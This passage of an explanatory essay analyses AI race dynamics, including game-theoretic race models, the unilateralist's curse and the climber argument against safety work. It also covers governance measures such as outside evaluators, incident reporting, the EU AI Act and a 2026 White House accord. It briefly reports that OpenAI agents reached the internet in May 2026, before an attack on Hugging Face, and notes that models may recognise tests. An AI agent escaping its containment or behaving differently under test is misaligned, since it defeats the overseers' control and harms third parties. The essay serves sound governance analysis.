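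| Maximum capability | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, the teams are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because they cannot tell whether they are behind or in a close race. When enmity is low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, because a team that knows only that its own capability is low will take risks to catch up, even if its rival is weaker.

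The information in the model is about how good each team is at building AI, so the model is not an argument for ignorance about safety. Every team in it knows exactly how much danger it has accepted, and none is walking blind. In reality, a safety test is one of the precautions that a hurried company can drop, and a company that drops it does not know what level of safety it has chosen.

The finding about capability also assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. A state that leads by 0.3 might win 57% of the time if luck matters a great deal and 95% of the time if small leads are decisive. When states learn about their rivals, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut back sharply on safety. Unless small leads are highly decisive, the first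 effect is larger, so public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge.

Better information about a rival might have slowed the race to build the atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein, who said after the war that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were lagging were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The study concludes that competition can make a risk worth taking even for someone who does not underestimate it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who could not accept falling behind a rival might likewise knowingly tolerate a double-digit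 chance of losing control of AI.

Gan estimates how much a race might add to the danger. In his model, a laboratory that speeds up is more likely to win the commercial prize but bears only part of the extra danger. Three racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure he again takes from the AI Futures Project. If a common rule made them all slow down, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. When he starts from 25% instead, the rule lowers the chance to about 4%. The exact numbers deserve little trust, but slowing down together greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe in both cases. If only one laboratory slows to the same pace, its rivals slow only partly, and the chance falls from 75% to 57%.

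He also finds that complete openness would slow the race. If every laboratory immediately published its capability findings, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Armstrong and colleagues reach a different result because their teams learn how capable a rival is without gaining its abilities, so one team can still lead. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign competitors.

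### The most optimistic developer decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why even developers who want only the common good can go wrong if any one of them can act alone.

Suppose several developers could each release the same kind of model, and its harms would exceed its benefits by one unit. Each developer estimates the net value honestly, but with a random error whose standard deviation is also one unit, so about two thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the truth. A developer releases the model if its estimate is above zero, which requires an overestimate of more than one unit. This happens about 16% of the time.

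If each of N developers has a chance p of making this mistake, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases the model is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With five developers this is about 58%, and with ten it is about 82%. The average estimate is correct, but the developer with the highest estimate determines what happens to everyone. The developer that releases a harmful model is therefore likely to be the one most mistaken about it.

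Sharing information can prevent most of these mistakes. If the five developers averaged their estimates before deciding, the standard deviation of the average would be about 0.45, and they would wrongly release the model only about 1.3% of the time. But this works only if their errors are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would make the same error, and the average would be no better than a single estimate.

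Developers that cannot share their estimates can still correct for this problem by requiring stronger evidence before they release. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a developer should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there is one other developer, and above 1 when there are three others. In the example above, the higher threshold would cut the chance that at least one of four developers mistakenly releases from about 50% to 9%.

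Critics doubt that acting alone is usually harmful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people mistakenly apply the idea to all agents. Developers who adjust for the effect do largely escape it. The effect also works in reverse, since a single pessimist can stop a useful project if any one of five parties can veto it.

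AI companies can also watch what their rivals do. A company that sees four others hold back a similar model has a reason to reconsider, although it may not know whether they were worried about safety or about cost. But the calculation leaves out companies' commercial interest in releasing their models. This interest pushes all their estimates in the same direction, so even the average may be too optimistic.

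### Spending safety gains on speed

A discovery that makes AI safer may lead companies to take more risks, as some drivers do when they have seat belts. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model of this effect by Robert Trager and four colleagues. They assume that developers have to trade some performance for safety. For example, an agent that explains its reasoning in a form people can read may be slower than one that does not, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

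Suppose researchers find a way to keep an agent's reasoning readable with less loss of performance. A company can then keep its agent's performance the same and make it safer, or accept the old level of risk and build a more powerful agent. A company with close rivals will be tempted to do the second, so competition can cancel the whole safety benefit.

Safety gains help most reliably when companies have already pushed performance as far as they practically can. These companies gain little from taking more risk, so any improvement in safety reduces the danger. A small safety discovery may therefore do more good among reckless companies than among fairly careful ones, which still have precautions they could drop in response. Large enough gains help in both cases. In the model, a safety discovery can also raise the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

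Gan's calculations suggest that racing laboratories would lose part of the benefit of more productive safety research. If safety research became 25% more productive and laboratories did not speed up, the chance of catastrophe in his main case would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on making AI more capable from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. For this and larger improvements, their response cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

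These results concern methods that make AI safer. Information about how dangerous a model is can lead a developer to speed up if the news is good or slow down if it is bad. If the information is accurate, the developer is at least responding to the real danger. False reassurance is worse, because a developer that speeds up after a misleading test takes on more risk with no safety gain to offset it.

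### The doomed climber

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) makes a more radical argument that safety work can do harm. It uses the analogy of a climber who is four feet off the ground and asks you for chalk to improve her grip. If you are certain that she will fall at some point, you should not give it to her, because the chalk will only help her climb higher first, and she will break her neck instead of her ankle.

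Cappelen and colleagues think AI may be in the same position. Their argument assumes that a serious failure is certain, that a more powerful AI will do more damage when it fails, and that safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. If all this is true, and one should not do what one expects to make matters worse, it is better not to provide the safety measures. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, since clean instruments do not grow more dangerous. They offer the argument as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion.

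The conclusion that a safety measure can increase damage depends largely on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose that without the measure AI will certainly fail and do 10 units of damage, and that with the measure any failure will come later and do 15. If failure remains certain, the measure adds 5 units of damage. But if the measure lowers the chance of failure to 60%, the expected damage is 9 units, and the measure is worth having.

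Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and eventually become almost perfect. They doubt this is possible, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and because precise control is much harder than causing damage. This objection is serious if AI keeps growing more powerful without limit, but weaker if people can stop at a level of power they know how to control.

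Cappelen and colleagues also consider the reply that people might learn from failures, as aircraft designers learned from the Comet. They answer that if safety measures make the first failure worse, those measures will make each later failure worse in the same way. Their answer leaves out the possibility that a lesson from one failure prevents the next. Another reply is that people could limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some such measures help but doubt that any could contain the worst disasters.

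Another weakness of their argument is that it ranks choices by how bad the first failure will be. They illustrate the problem with a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, when you can save only the village. Saving the village makes the first successful attack much bigger, but it still saves 2,000 lives. They reply that AI is different because the later disasters are not certain, and an early disaster might make people more careful.

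The story of the climber and the chalk fits false reassurance much better than it fits safety information. A company that trusts a misleading test keeps building and using more powerful systems, and discovers the fault only when a failure would do more harm. A test that reveals a dangerous fault in a laboratory is more like telling the climber that the rock above her is loose, which gives her a reason to come down.

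### Measures that produce information or action

A public measure can make the "walking blind" scenario less likely by producing information that developers lack, or by making someone act on information that already exists. The committee that studied leaded petrol in 1926 produced information, but nobody had a duty to follow its advice.

Outside evaluators who are embedded in a company for weeks or months mainly provide information. They can examine internal models, monitoring systems and records that ordinary pre-release tests do not cover. METR and Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review, and OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors. But access alone does not let evaluators delay a model, and a company that chooses its evaluators and reviews what they publish keeps some control over the evidence, as Ethyl did.

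A safety case can show outsiders which evidence is missing. Its value depends on whether critics are allowed to challenge its assumptions and whether a weak case has consequences. Gan's main source, the AI Futures Project, imagines a system in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a limit on that risk. The group guesses that this would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Nobody can check that figure, but the limit would give a company a strong reason to act on an assessment it disliked.

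Incident reports can help prevent later incidents. If the law had required OpenAI to tell a government body within days that its agents had reached the internet in May 2026, someone outside the company could have asked questions before the attack on Hugging Face. But a reporting rule covers only what a company notices, and it may discourage monitoring if only companies that monitor well have anything embarrassing to report. Kierans and colleagues suggest learning from computer security, where developers are expected to keep monitoring, disclose weaknesses in a coordinated way and repair them.

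Laws can apply to companies that would never volunteer for an audit. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, however people use them. Kierans and colleagues explain that the law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate these models itself, so it does not have to rely entirely on a company's own account. This power produces information only if the Commission uses it and has staff who can design tests that the models do not recognise as tests.

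It is less clear how far existing laws cover models that a company uses only internally. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and proposals and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could include internal use. Some of these texts say so explicitly. For the others, a regulator or court would have to adopt that reading, and until then a company could plausibly claim that the rules apply only once a model is released to the public.

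The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could produce some information about whether advanced AI is safe. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, a team that checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. If the companies do this well, bad news should be more likely to reach their leaders than it was at OpenAI in early July.

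The accord does much less to make anyone act. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not require the companies to publish the audit results. It also does not address how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model they have as much reason to race as before. The model cannot predict how good the audits will be. The accord suggests that turning the four steps into law may make sense over time. This would make them binding, but each company would still choose its own speed.

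A common speed limit would address the race directly, but it would be hard to arrange. Companies that agree on one may violate competition law, and each would gain by secretly exceeding the limit, so they would need a way to check on one another. *The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, examines a bargain between rival states in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because the lagging state gains more by keeping it than by racing. It is harder to reach when the rewards for being first are very high, as many governments and companies believe they are for AI.
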